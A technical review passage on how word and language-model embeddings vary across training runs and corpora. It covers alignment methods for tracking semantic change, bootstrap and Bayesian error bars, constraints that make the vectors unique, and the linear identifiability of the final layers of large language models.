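In 2025 Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which needs no known pairs to translate between models that give a vector to a whole passage of text. Its neural networks map each model's vectors into a shared space and then into the other model's space. During training, the networks never receive the same passage in both spaces. The training is designed to produce vectors that resemble genuine ones from the target model, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep their similarities to one another. The translated vectors were close to those the target model would have produced. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who steals a database of vectors could use such a translation to learn about the texts behind them.

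Two sets of vectors can be matched without known pairs only if the sets have distinctive shapes, such as the spike of food words that recurs across languages. Vec2vec uses nonlinear networks, though, so its success doesn't show that different models' spaces are rotations of each other.

### Tracking meaning over time

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) made Procrustes alignment the standard tool for historical work. They trained embeddings for each decade on six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, some reaching back to 1800. They aligned each decade with the next and measured a word's change, which they call semantic displacement, as the cosine distance between its two aligned vectors.

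They compared 300-dimensional SGNS vectors with two kinds of vectors built from positive PMI tables. The first kind uses the full table, which needs no alignment because each column stands for a particular context word. The second uses a version of the table compressed by singular value decomposition.

One test used 28 shifts in meaning already known to linguists, such as "broadcast" moving from the scattering of seeds to radio, and "awful" from "majestic" to "disgusting". It tracked the cosine between two words, for example "awful" and "disgusting", within each decade. On the largest English collection, SGNS got the direction of every shift right, and 88.9 per cent were statistically significant. On a collection about 2,000 times smaller, the figures were 87.5 and 50 per cent. Rotations don't affect cosines within a decade, so the test doesn't measure the quality of the alignment.

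In the test that did depend on alignment, Hamilton and colleagues ranked the words of English fiction by how far their vectors moved between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the top ten SGNS words to be genuine shifts in meaning, compared with four for the compressed vectors and one for the full PMI table. "Wanting", for instance, went from meaning "lacking" to meaning "wishing". "Romance" was a false positive caused by advertisements on book covers. Ten words per method is a small sample, and the researchers who judged them had also designed the method.

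Hamilton and colleagues used the displacements to propose two laws of change. Under these laws, frequent words change more slowly, and among equally frequent words, those with more varied uses change faster. The laws depend more on the size of each displacement than a list of striking examples does, so measurement noise affects them more.

### How much do runs still disagree?

A rotation doesn't change a word's nearest neighbours, so if two runs list different ones, something else must separate the runs.

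Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, trained SGNS three times with identical settings on each of several collections of five-word snippets from Google Books. They measured the share of words for which all three runs gave the same nearest neighbour.

| Text | Snippets | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 143 million | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 4,658 million | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
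| German, 1900–1904 | 135 million | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 546 million | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Even in the best case, the three runs differed on the nearest neighbour of 43 per cent of words. In English fiction from 1900–1904, the word closest to "romantic" was "lazzaroni" (poor people of Naples) in one run, "fanciful" in another and "melancholies" in the third. A literary historian who had only one of these runs could have reached quite a different interpretation depending on which run it was.

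The three runs nevertheless had almost identical scores on tests of word similarity. A steady benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee steady neighbours.

*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018) compares lists of a word's ten nearest neighbours across training runs. In three word2vec runs on arts articles from the *New York Times*, any two lists for "international" shared four words on average. All three lists included "metropolitan" and "national", but "philadelphia" and "jazz" each appeared in only one. The corpus has fewer than 700,000 words, which is very small for word2vec.

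They then trained word2vec, GloVe and compressed PMI vectors on seven corpora, with five different numbers of dimensions, and repeated the two randomised methods five times in each setting. They tracked 2,521 words across all the embeddings. Within a single corpus, GloVe was the most stable method and word2vec was considerably less stable. Averaged over all the comparisons, nouns kept about 30 per cent of their neighbours and numerals 47 per cent. These averages include pairs of embeddings from different corpora and different methods, so they overstate the disagreement between repeat runs.

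Nearest-neighbour lists from separate runs agree better with more text and identical settings. In *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, Pierrejean and Tanguy trained SGNS five times on each of four corpora, three of about 100 million words and one of about 3 billion. Between two runs, 16 to 22 per cent of a word's 25 nearest neighbours changed. The figure was highest for the largest corpus, but that corpus also had a vocabulary of 184,396 words, about six times the size of the next largest, so each list was drawn from more candidate words.

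Stability also depends on the kind of word. In the two general corpora, neighbours of concrete nouns such as "kitchen" and "grandmother" were more stable than those of abstract nouns such as "legacy". In a corpus of papers about language processing, the neighbours of "recall" and "precision" were very stable, while those of "carrot" and "turtle", which occur there mostly in example sentences, varied a lot.

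### Which documents happened to be in the corpus

Repeated runs on the same text measure only the variation caused by randomness in training. Someone studying a court or a newspaper usually also wants conclusions that would hold if a few documents had been missing. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, separated these sources of variation by training 50 models in each of three settings. The first kept the documents in a fixed order, the second shuffled them, and the third drew a bootstrap sample, which has as many documents as the original collection, picked at random with replacement. Such a sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the documents and repeats others.

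The study used six small corpora from newspapers, Reddit and United States appeals courts. For SGNS, GloVe and latent semantic analysis, bootstrap sampling made cosines clearly more variable than changing the random seed or the document order did. In one court's opinions, an SGNS model placed "pregnancy" nearest to "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion". Another SGNS model, trained on a different bootstrap sample of the same opinions, placed it nearest to "trimester", "surgery" and "incarceration". Only "surgery" appeared in both models' lists of the ten nearest words. A reader would think the judges were concerned with abortion law after seeing the first list, but with prisons after seeing the second.

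Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosines over many bootstrap samples and reporting how much they vary. The runs don't need to be aligned, since cosines computed within each run are already comparable across runs.

Retraining embeddings on newer text can change the predictions of classifiers built on them, even after the embeddings are aligned. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained embeddings on copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion words. They used GloVe, CBOW and matrix completion, but not skip-gram. They aligned each pair of embeddings with Procrustes, trained a classifier on each, and counted how often the two classifiers disagreed. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and labelling names of people, places and organisations. Between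 3.6 and 25.9 per cent of predictions changed, depending on the task, the method and the memory per word. Doubling the memory, by using more dimensions or more bits per number, lowered the disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

### What causes the disagreement?

Much of the difference between runs' neighbour lists comes from near-ties. Pierrejean and Tanguy give the example of "telescope", whose average cosine over five runs was 0.67 with "wavelength" and 0.62 with "lens". The standard deviations were only 0.013 and 0.005. If a word has dozens of neighbours with cosines between 0.60 and 0.65, shifts of this size can reorder the list and push some words off it. Comparing neighbour lists therefore makes two runs look more different than comparing cosines does.

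The small shifts have several possible sources. Word2vec draws new negative samples, window sizes and common words to skip in each run, so the objective and its best product differ slightly between runs. Training may also stop early or end at a local optimum. In Hellrich and Hahn's experiments, agreement on English fiction from 1900–1904 rose from 0.11 after one pass to 0.40 after ten, which suggests that stopping early matters a good deal. But the gains became small after about five passes, well before the runs agreed, so more training alone is unlikely to remove the remaining disagreement.

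Rare words may vary more between runs, because a few dozen occurrences must determine hundreds of numbers, but the evidence is mixed. In a regression by Wendlandt and colleagues, frequency alone explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in stability. However, their words had to occur in all seven corpora, which excludes most rare words, and their comparisons mixed methods and subjects. Pierrejean and Tanguy report correlations of −0.15 to −0.42 between frequency and variation, which means that more frequent nouns vary less, although their text describes the opposite effect. They also found that very rare and very common words both vary more than words of middling frequency.

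Distorted angles could also change neighbours between runs, but they are probably a minor cause for word2vec, because its runs should all end close to a balanced solution. Anyone who has kept the context vectors can test this by comparing neighbour lists computed from the rows of $WC^{\top}$, which don't depend on A. If those lists agreed between runs but the usual ones didn't, distortion would be the cause. None of these studies reports such a test for skip-gram.

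Leszczynski and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Matrix completion gives each word a single vector and fits the dot products between words, so only rotations leave its objective unchanged. Classifiers built on its embeddings also disagreed. Leszczynski and colleagues also proved that a linear regression's predictions for the words it was fitted to depend only on the space spanned by the columns of the embedding matrix. Any invertible map leaves that space unchanged, so two runs that differed only by such a map would give identical predictions.

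From this they built a measure of how much the spaces spanned by two embeddings differ. Across pairs of GloVe embeddings with different numbers of dimensions and levels of compression, the measure had a correlation of 0.84 with disagreement on one sentiment task. The overlap of neighbour lists did about as well, at 0.86, but semantic displacement, the aligned distance used in historical work, reached only 0.34. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in the fitted product, caused by changed text, randomness in training or compression, rather than from the choice of A.

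### Noise that looks like change

Cosine distance can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out when we measure how far a word has moved. Suppose each of two aligned vectors is the true vector plus independent noise, and that the noise has a squared length of $r^2$ times that of the true vector. In high dimensions the expected cosine distance is then about

$$1-\frac{1}{1+r^2}=\frac{r^2}{1+r^2},$$

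even though the meaning hasn't changed. If $r^2$ is 0.1 for a common word, the distance is 0.09. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to frequency, a word ten times rarer has an $r^2$ of 1 and a distance of 0.5. Rare words would then seem to change faster, just as one of the proposed laws says.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested this with a corpus in which no change was possible. They took English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled the snippets between decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century. They repeated the analysis of Hamilton and colleagues on compressed PMI vectors, aligned with Procrustes. The words still appeared to change, though less than in the original corpus. The correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.748 in the original corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

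| Share of the variance in change explained | Genuine decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed vectors, frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Compressed vectors, frequency and variety of uses | 68% | 60% |
| Full PMI table, frequency | 8% | 0% |
| Full PMI table, frequency and variety of uses | 9% | 4% |

The two laws therefore describe at most a modest effect. Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute the exaggeration mainly to compression. They compared PMI vectors of the same text before and after compression, which requires no alignment, and found that compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones. They report a similar link between frequency and apparent change for SGNS.

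Hamilton and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They based their laws on SGNS because they started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors, which they expected to protect rare words from spurious movement. They also noted that this might create the opposite bias, since frequent words receive more updates and can move further from their starting vectors.

Alignment can introduce errors, as when "king" and "nail" appeared to turn by 10 degrees because "apple" had moved. *Fake it Till You Make It* (2021) objects to fitting one rotation to the whole vocabulary for this reason. The rotation can bring together the two vectors of a word that has changed, such as "bit" after it acquired its computing sense, and separate the vectors of an unchanged word. In 2019 Dubossarsky and other colleagues compared methods with and without alignment, again using shuffled text as a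 control, and found that aligned models were noisier.

### Avoiding alignment

An alternative to comparing separate runs is to train a single model on all the text. Each word under study gets a separate word vector for each period, such as "awful (1850s)" and "awful (1990s)", but all periods share the same context vectors. All the vectors then come from one run and share one orientation.

For SGNS, we can also say what the difference between two such vectors means. With enough dimensions, its dot product with the context vector $\mathbf{c}$ of a word c is

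$$(\mathbf{w}_{1990}-\mathbf{w}_{1850})\cdot\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w_{1990},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(w_{1850},c).$$

If "terrible" occurs near "awful" twice as often as chance in the 1850s and eight times as often as chance in the 1990s, the log of the ratio to chance increases by log 4, or about 1.39. The dot product doesn't depend on the choice of A. The method assumes that the context words have mostly kept their meanings, and estimates for rare words are still noisy.

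Other joint methods give every period its own vectors but discourage them from moving. *An Improved Historical Embedding without Alignment* (2019) describes one that adds the penalty

$$\tau\sum_t\lVert W^{(t-1)}-W^{(t)}\rVert^2.$$

At τ = 0, the periods are independent and their orientations are arbitrary. As τ grows, the vectors for all periods become identical. Intermediate values keep the orientations aligned but also reduce the measured change in meaning, especially for rare words, which have little text to move them from their earlier positions.

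Starting each period's training from the previous period's vectors is simpler. The new run starts in the old orientation and usually stays near it, although the objective doesn't require this. A word that rarely occurs in the new text keeps its old vector, so it looks stable. Hellrich and Hahn point out that the models also have to be trained one after another, which takes longer.

Comparing a word's nearest neighbours in each period avoids alignment, and the result is easy to read. For example, "broadcast" has lost "seed" and gained "radio". Short neighbour lists are unstable because many words are almost equally close, so it is better to compare the word's cosines with a few hundred fixed words in each period. With either method, the change between periods has to be larger than the change between repeat runs on the same period to be evidence that the word's use changed. A difference of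 one fifth in a word's neighbours between the 1900s and the 1990s would not be enough, because Pierrejean and Tanguy found at least that much difference between two runs on the same text.

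## Can the model be restricted to a single solution?

Retraining a model dozens of times shows how much its vectors vary, but it takes a lot of computing. Statisticians usually fit a model once and calculate standard errors from how steeply the log-likelihood falls around its peak. This doesn't work for skip-gram, because in some directions the log-likelihood doesn't fall at all. With one word, one context and d = 1, it is a function ℓ of the product wc. Its matrix of second derivatives at the peak is

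$$\ell''(wc)\begin{pmatrix}c^2&wc\\wc&w^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is zero, because $c^2w^2-(wc)^2=0$. Standard errors come from the inverse of this matrix, which therefore doesn't exist. With d = 300, there are 90,000 such flat directions.

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a distribution that describes which vectors are plausible before seeing the text. They combine the prior with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution, then draw many sets of vectors from it. They normally average the draws to get a posterior mean. They also run several independent chains of draws and compare them using a statistic, R̂, which is close to 1 if the chains agree. Both steps require coordinate 17 to be the same quantity in every draw. If the orientation changes from draw to draw, the average is meaningless, and R̂ can indicate disagreement even when the chains agree on every prediction.

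### Constraints that leave one solution

Carrington and colleagues remove the freedom with two sets of constraints. The first, which they also tried in their similarity tests, is $W^{\top}W=I$. It makes the columns of W perpendicular and of length 1. If WA also satisfies it, then $A^{\top}A=A^{\top}W^{\top}WA=I$, so A is a rotation.

The second set applies to C. Its columns must be perpendicular and run from longest to shortest, and the first non-zero entry of each must be positive. $C^{\top}C$ is then a diagonal matrix Λ with entries in descending order. A rotation Q that respects these rules has to leave Λ as it is, so $Q^{\top}\Lambda Q=\Lambda$, or ΛQ = QΛ. Entry by entry, this says

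$$(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\,Q_{ij}=0.$$

If the λs all differ, every off-diagonal entry of Q is zero. Q can then only flip signs, which the sign rule forbids, so each product $WC^{\top}$ has exactly one solution.

Carrington and colleagues state the result without excluding ties, but it fails if two λs are equal. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.41&1.41\\1.41&-1.41\end{pmatrix}$$

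both satisfy all the rules for C, and a rotation turns one into the other. Exact ties are unlikely in real text. Near-ties are common, though, and make these axes as unstable as principal axes, because the constraints simply select W = U and C = VΣ from the singular value decomposition of the product. Anyone can therefore impose them after training without changing a single prediction.

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, show when such axes are stable enough for error bars. They study tables of yes-or-no answers with a model much like SGNS, plus an intercept for each column. They prove that the vectors gradient descent returns are approximately normally distributed around the true ones, up to an unknown rotation. A confidence region for particular coordinates requires an estimate of that rotation. The rotation can be estimated if the gaps between the singular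 values are large compared with the noise, or if the hidden factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, in which case varimax finds the axes.

The theory applies to tables with very few factors. One condition, in simplified form, is that the shorter side of the table must be much larger than $(\log n)^{4d}$, where n is the longer side and d is the number of factors. For n = 100,000, this expression is about 17,500 with one factor and 300 million with two, so the theory offers no guarantee for a 300-dimensional embedding.

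### Draws on a shell

Yrjänäinen and colleagues treat SGNS as a Bayesian model. Their prior gives every coordinate of every vector an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The logarithm of this prior is the negative of Mu and colleagues' penalty, plus a constant. The most probable set of vectors, called the MAP estimate, is therefore a solution to the penalised problem, and the only remaining freedom is rotation.

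Rotations alone are enough to keep the posterior from concentrating around a single solution. In a simulation with ten words, two dimensions and 20,000 pairs, the draws for one word vector formed a ring around the origin, because the data and the prior determined the vector's length fairly well but gave no information about its direction. In more dimensions the ring becomes a spherical shell, and a plot of just two coordinates looks more like an ordinary bell-shaped cloud, so a user could easily miss the problem.

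The posterior mean lies at the centre of the shell, where every vector is zero. This is because reversing every vector is one of the rotations, so W and C are exactly as probable as −W and −C. A model that used these mean vectors would give every pair a probability of one half. More text makes the shell thinner but doesn't move its centre.

### Fixing d context vectors

As a remedy, Yrjänäinen and colleagues propose choosing d context words and fixing their vectors in advance. Let $C_I$ be the d by d matrix of those context vectors, $C_J$ the matrix of the remaining context vectors, and M the invertible matrix of values we want $C_I$ to have.

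This costs nothing in likelihood. Take any solution in which $C_I$ is invertible, as it practically always is, and apply the map A with

$$A^{-\top}=C_I^{-1}M.$$

The chosen context vectors become $C_IC_I^{-1}M=M$, and W changes to WA, which keeps the product the same. The restricted model can therefore make every prediction the free model can.

If the columns of W are linearly independent, the restricted model also has only one pair W, C for each product. Suppose that W, C and W′, C′ have the same product, and that C and C′ both have M in their fixed rows. The columns of the product for the fixed contexts give $WM^{\top}=W'M^{\top}$, and since M is invertible, W = W′. The remaining columns then give $WC_J^{\top}=WC_J'^{\top}$. Because the columns of W are independent, we can cancel W, so the free context vectors agree too. Fixing M removes d² degrees of freedom, one for each of its entries.

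In the earlier example with three words and two contexts, we could fix context a at (1, 0) and context b at (0, 1). The word vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then become (2, −1), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). The coordinates of each new vector are the word's dot products with a and b.

### Do the error bars hold up?

Yrjänäinen and colleagues sample from the restricted posterior by first finding a MAP estimate and fixing d context vectors at their MAP values. If we hold all the context vectors constant, finding one word's vector is an ordinary logistic regression with the context vectors as predictors. Their Gibbs sampler draws every word vector this way, then holds the word vectors constant, draws the free context vectors, and repeats.

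They compared it with three other methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is an accurate general-purpose sampler that becomes very slow for large models. The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on the MAP estimate. Mean-field variational inference, until then the standard choice for Bayesian embeddings, fits a distribution in which all coordinates are independent.

The table shows how often a 90 per cent interval for $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})$ contained the true value, in simulations with 100 words and five dimensions.

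| Simulated pairs | HMC | Gibbs | Laplace | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| 10,000 | 89.7% | 89.5% | 97.7% | 84.5% |
| 100,000 | 89.9% | 89.6% | 91.9% | 86.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 89.9% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 79.5% |

The Gibbs sampler stayed within one percentage point of 90 per cent in every setting, including those with 200 words and 20 dimensions. The Laplace approximation needs a lot of data, and in one setting it fell to 33.6 per cent, perhaps partly because of rounding errors. Mean-field intervals became too narrow as the data grew.

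This is good evidence that the Gibbs sampler is correct, but weaker evidence about real text. The true vectors came from the same kind of distribution as the prior, so any correct sampler's intervals should have about the right coverage. The simulated pairs were also independent, unlike pairs from a text. When "old" stands next to "dog", skip-gram counts the event twice, once with each word at the centre, and a document that mentions a dog once will probably mention one again. Treating such pairs as independent should make the intervals too narrow. Finally, the probabilities in the test don't depend on A, so the test would make sense without any fixed vectors. The simulations don't report coverage for coordinates or cosines.

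Yrjänäinen and colleagues tested on real data whether the posterior mean predicts held-out pairs better than the MAP estimate does. They used MovieLens film ratings, with films in place of words, and speeches from the US Congress. The scores are log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

| Data | Training pairs | Posterior mean (Gibbs) | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, d = 20 | 85,000 | −0.732 | −0.780 |
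| | 170,000 | −0.681 | −0.725 |
| | 425,000 | −0.646 | −0.672 |
| | 850,000 | −0.638 | −0.657 |
| Congress, d = 50 | 100,000 | −0.765 | −0.893 |
| | 500,000 | −0.756 | −0.865 |
| | 1,000,000 | −0.725 | −0.790 |
| | 5,000,000 | −0.655 | −0.663 |

The posterior mean scores higher than the MAP estimate in every row, and the gap is larger when data are scarce. But the figures appear to be averages per pair. If so, a model that gives every pair a probability of one half would score log ½, or −0.693, and even the posterior mean does worse than that in four of the eight rows. The prior is probably too loose. With λ = 1 and 50 dimensions, dot products of vectors drawn from it have a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly two thirds of pairs would have a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. A tighter prior might have helped the MAP estimate and reduced the posterior mean's advantage.

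Computing time is the other obstacle. For 603 films, 100 dimensions and a million pairs, the Gibbs sampler needed about 37 seconds per draw, or more than ten hours for 1,000 draws. HMC produced only a handful of draws within the time limit. The Congress model had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, while word2vec vocabularies often have hundreds of thousands.

### The fixed vectors are a convention

Once the context vectors are fixed, coordinate 17 is the same quantity in every draw, so we can average it and give it an error bar, though a narrow error bar doesn't mean that the coordinate represents a concept such as royalty. The quantity depends on M. If M is the identity matrix, coordinate 17 is the word's dot product with the seventeenth fixed context vector, which belongs to whichever word the user put in that position. If M comes from a MAP estimate, the coordinates keep that estimate's arbitrary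 orientation.

M also affects the cosines. In the three-word example, the cosine between words 1 and 2 rose from 0 to 0.32 when we fixed the contexts at (1, 0) and (0, 1). MAP values are a sensible choice for the cosines because a MAP estimate is balanced.

With a prior, even the predictions can depend on M. Suppose d = 1, λ = 1 and the fixed context has the value m. The word's coordinate has a prior standard deviation of 1, so its dot product with that context has a prior standard deviation of m. At m = 0.5, the prior puts 95 per cent of its weight on probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. At m = 5, almost any probability is plausible. This difference would be negligible with a large corpus, but not for a word that occurs only a dozen times.

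Yrjänäinen and colleagues fixed the last 50 context vectors in the vocabulary in one run and 50 randomly chosen ones in another, then compared the posteriors for the cosines of "speak" with "law" and "that" with "it". The posteriors looked almost the same, and R̂ between the runs was 1.0012 for both pairs. However, two pairs of common words are a small sample, and both runs used MAP values, so the check doesn't cover other choices of M. It also provides little evidence about fixing the vectors of very rare context words. The dot products of these vectors are poorly known, and since every other vector is measured against the fixed ones, the uncertainty could spread to all the cosines.

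Factor analysts face a similar problem, and often make the table of loadings unique by requiring zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it. They give the remaining loadings independent normal priors, cut off at zero on the diagonal. Leung and Drton (2014), in *Order-invariant prior specification in Bayesian factor analysis*, explain why this prior makes the results depend on the order of the variables. With six factors, the first variable has one free loading and the sixth has six, so the prior gives the sixth variable six times as much expected variance from the factors. In their simulation with 15 variables and only 30 observations, reordering the variables visibly shifted the posteriors of the variances, which no rotation affects. They instead start from a prior that treats all directions alike and work out what it implies for the restricted table, so that the order has no effect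 on the variances.

We can also keep the prior unchanged, let the orientation vary during sampling, and align the draws afterwards. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) takes this approach for factor models, and *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) begins by applying varimax to each draw. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in nutrition and genomics data* (2025) uses Procrustes alignment to a reference table. Aligning the draws would suit SGNS with a Gaussian prior, where only rotations need correcting. No context word would have a special role, but the orientation of the coordinates would still depend on the user's choice of reference.

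### Error bars without a unique solution

Someone who only wants to know how certain a cosine is doesn't need unique coordinates, because the bootstrap that Antoniak and Mimno recommend works without them. It resamples whole documents, so it also accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same document, which the Bayesian model leaves out. However, it needs a full training run for every sample.

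Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, offer a much cheaper method for GloVe, which they call GloVe-V. They train the model once and then treat all the context vectors and bias terms as known. Each word vector is then the solution of a weighted linear regression, and the textbook formula gives its covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_w=\hat\sigma_w^2\Big(\sum_{c}f_{wc}\,\mathbf{c}\mathbf{c}^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

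The sum runs over the contexts that occur with w, $f_{wc}$ is GloVe's weight for the pair, and $\hat\sigma_w^2$ measures how badly the fitted vectors reproduce the word's log counts. One can use $\Sigma_w$ to calculate a standard error for a cosine, or for a bias score built from many cosines.

Vallebueno and colleagues applied this to 300-dimensional vectors trained on a century of American English. They could not statistically separate the three health-care occupations nearest to "doctor". The difference between its cosines with "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10. They also measured how closely the vectors associated Asian surnames with words for outsiders. Using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the association, which showed no significant trend across decades.

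Fixing d context vectors removes only the freedom in A. GloVe-V fixes every context vector, so it also leaves out real uncertainty about them, as Yrjänäinen and colleagues object. For common words this may matter little. Huang and Gu prove for their model that, in a large enough table, a row's vector is estimated as precisely as if the column vectors were known exactly, because the errors in the many column vectors largely average out. Their proof assumes that entries are missing at random and at the same rate everywhere, which is far from true of rare words. GloVe-V can't compute variances for the rarest words, because its regression needs more distinct contexts than dimensions. In a small corpus of *New York Times* articles, it produced variances for 36 per cent of words when the vectors had 300 dimensions and for 96 per cent when they had 50.

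The two methods also measure different things, so a word that occurs often but in only a few documents can have a wide bootstrap interval and a narrow GloVe-V one. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for testing sensitivity to particular documents and GloVe-V for hypothesis tests that take the corpus as given. A GloVe-V interval doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited text. GloVe's weights stop growing once a pair's count reaches 100, and 300 dimensions can't reproduce all the log counts exactly, so $\hat\sigma_w^2$ stays positive. The interval therefore reflects both the model's misfit and the scarcity of data.

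Before settling on GloVe, Vallebueno and colleagues tried a variational method on SGNS. The standard deviations were ten to a hundred times larger than the posterior means, and for rare words they hardly moved from their starting values. They concluded that the parameters had not trained properly. The symmetry may have contributed. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) shows that when many parameter settings have the same likelihood, mean-field methods tend to fall back towards the prior, which here is centred on zero.

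They describe their method as specific to GloVe, but the logistic regression inside the Gibbs sampler suggests a version for SGNS. With the context vectors held fixed, the covariance of a word vector is approximately

$$\Big(\sum_{c}(n^{+}_{wc}+n^{-}_{wc})\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})\,\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})\,\mathbf{c}\mathbf{c}^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

which is also the form of Huang and Gu's result. These intervals would shrink as the corpus grew, and adding λI inside the brackets for the prior would extend them to rare words. They would still ignore errors in the context vectors and count dependent pairs as independent evidence.

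## Do the same limits hold inside large language models?

A large language model ends with the same calculation as skip-gram. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, called the context x, it computes a hidden state $\mathbf{h}(x)$, a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector $\mathbf{u}_y$, and a softmax turns the dot products $\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$ into probabilities for the next token.

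In a large language model, the hidden states take the place of the word vectors, and the output vectors take the place of the context vectors. We can therefore apply any invertible map A to the hidden states and undo it in the output vectors without changing a prediction. The softmax also lets us add the same vector to every output vector. A language model might seem to allow more freedom than skip-gram, because it computes its hidden state from the whole context through many layers instead of looking up a word vector in a table.

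### The last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that the extra layers add no freedom at this point, provided that the outputs are varied enough. Suppose two models give the same probabilities in every context. In the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b, the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

$$(\mathbf{u}_a-\mathbf{u}_b)\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)=(\mathbf{u}'_a-\mathbf{u}'_b)\cdot\mathbf{h}'(x).$$

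Choose d pairs of tokens and make the differences between their output vectors the columns of two d by d matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then $L^{\top}\mathbf{h}(x)=L'^{\top}\mathbf{h}'(x)$. If both matrices have inverses,

$$\mathbf{h}'(x)=L'^{-\top}L^{\top}\,\mathbf{h}(x),$$

with the same matrix for every context. The two networks may differ in every weight, yet their last hidden states differ only by an invertible map.

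The diversity condition requires L and L′ to have inverses. A model with d dimensions needs at least d + 1 tokens to meet it, and a language model with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens has more than enough. An image classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional last layer fails the condition because ten output vectors have only nine independent differences. Its predictions don't constrain the other 55 dimensions.

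Roeder and colleagues compared four published sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced the hidden states to between 16 and 768 principal components, then looked for linear maps that made two models' vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. This agrees with the theorem, although the four models make different predictions and have hidden states of different widths. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the method loses its invariance to A when it drops the weaker principal components, because A changes which directions are weak.

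No two real models give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't extend easily to models that nearly agree. According to *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026), Nielsen and others showed in 2025 that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, doesn't guarantee that two models have similar last hidden states.

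*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes an "all-or-none" theorem about models with the same output distribution. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none of them. For example, if "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" in one model, it is parallel in all the others. The angle between that direction and the direction from English to French can still differ between models.

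### An inner product for concepts

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to settle such angles by adding the principle that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, language and gender can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't make both changes at once.

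They look for an inner product $\mathbf{g}^{\top}M\mathbf{g}'$ between concept directions in which this holds. The symmetric matrix $M$ has $d(d + 1)/2$ free entries, and $d$ mutually independent concepts impose $d(d - 1)/2$ conditions, which leaves $d$ numbers undetermined. To find $M$ without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that knowing the value of one of two such concepts for a random vocabulary word gives no information about the value of the other. This assumption relates $M$ to $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the output vectors, but still leaves $d$ numbers free. They set these to 1, which they admit is a choice without a principle behind it, and get $M=\Sigma^{-1}$.

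The resulting angles are the same in every equivalent solution. If an invertible matrix B changes each output direction $\mathbf{g}$ to $B\mathbf{g}$, the covariance becomes $B\Sigma B^{\top}$, and

$$(B\mathbf{g})^{\top}(B\Sigma B^{\top})^{-1}(B\mathbf{g}')=\mathbf{g}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}'.$$

This amounts to whitening the output vectors and then using ordinary angles.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, differences between matched words (such as "queen" and "king") lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added growing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the hidden state for "Long live the",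 "queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

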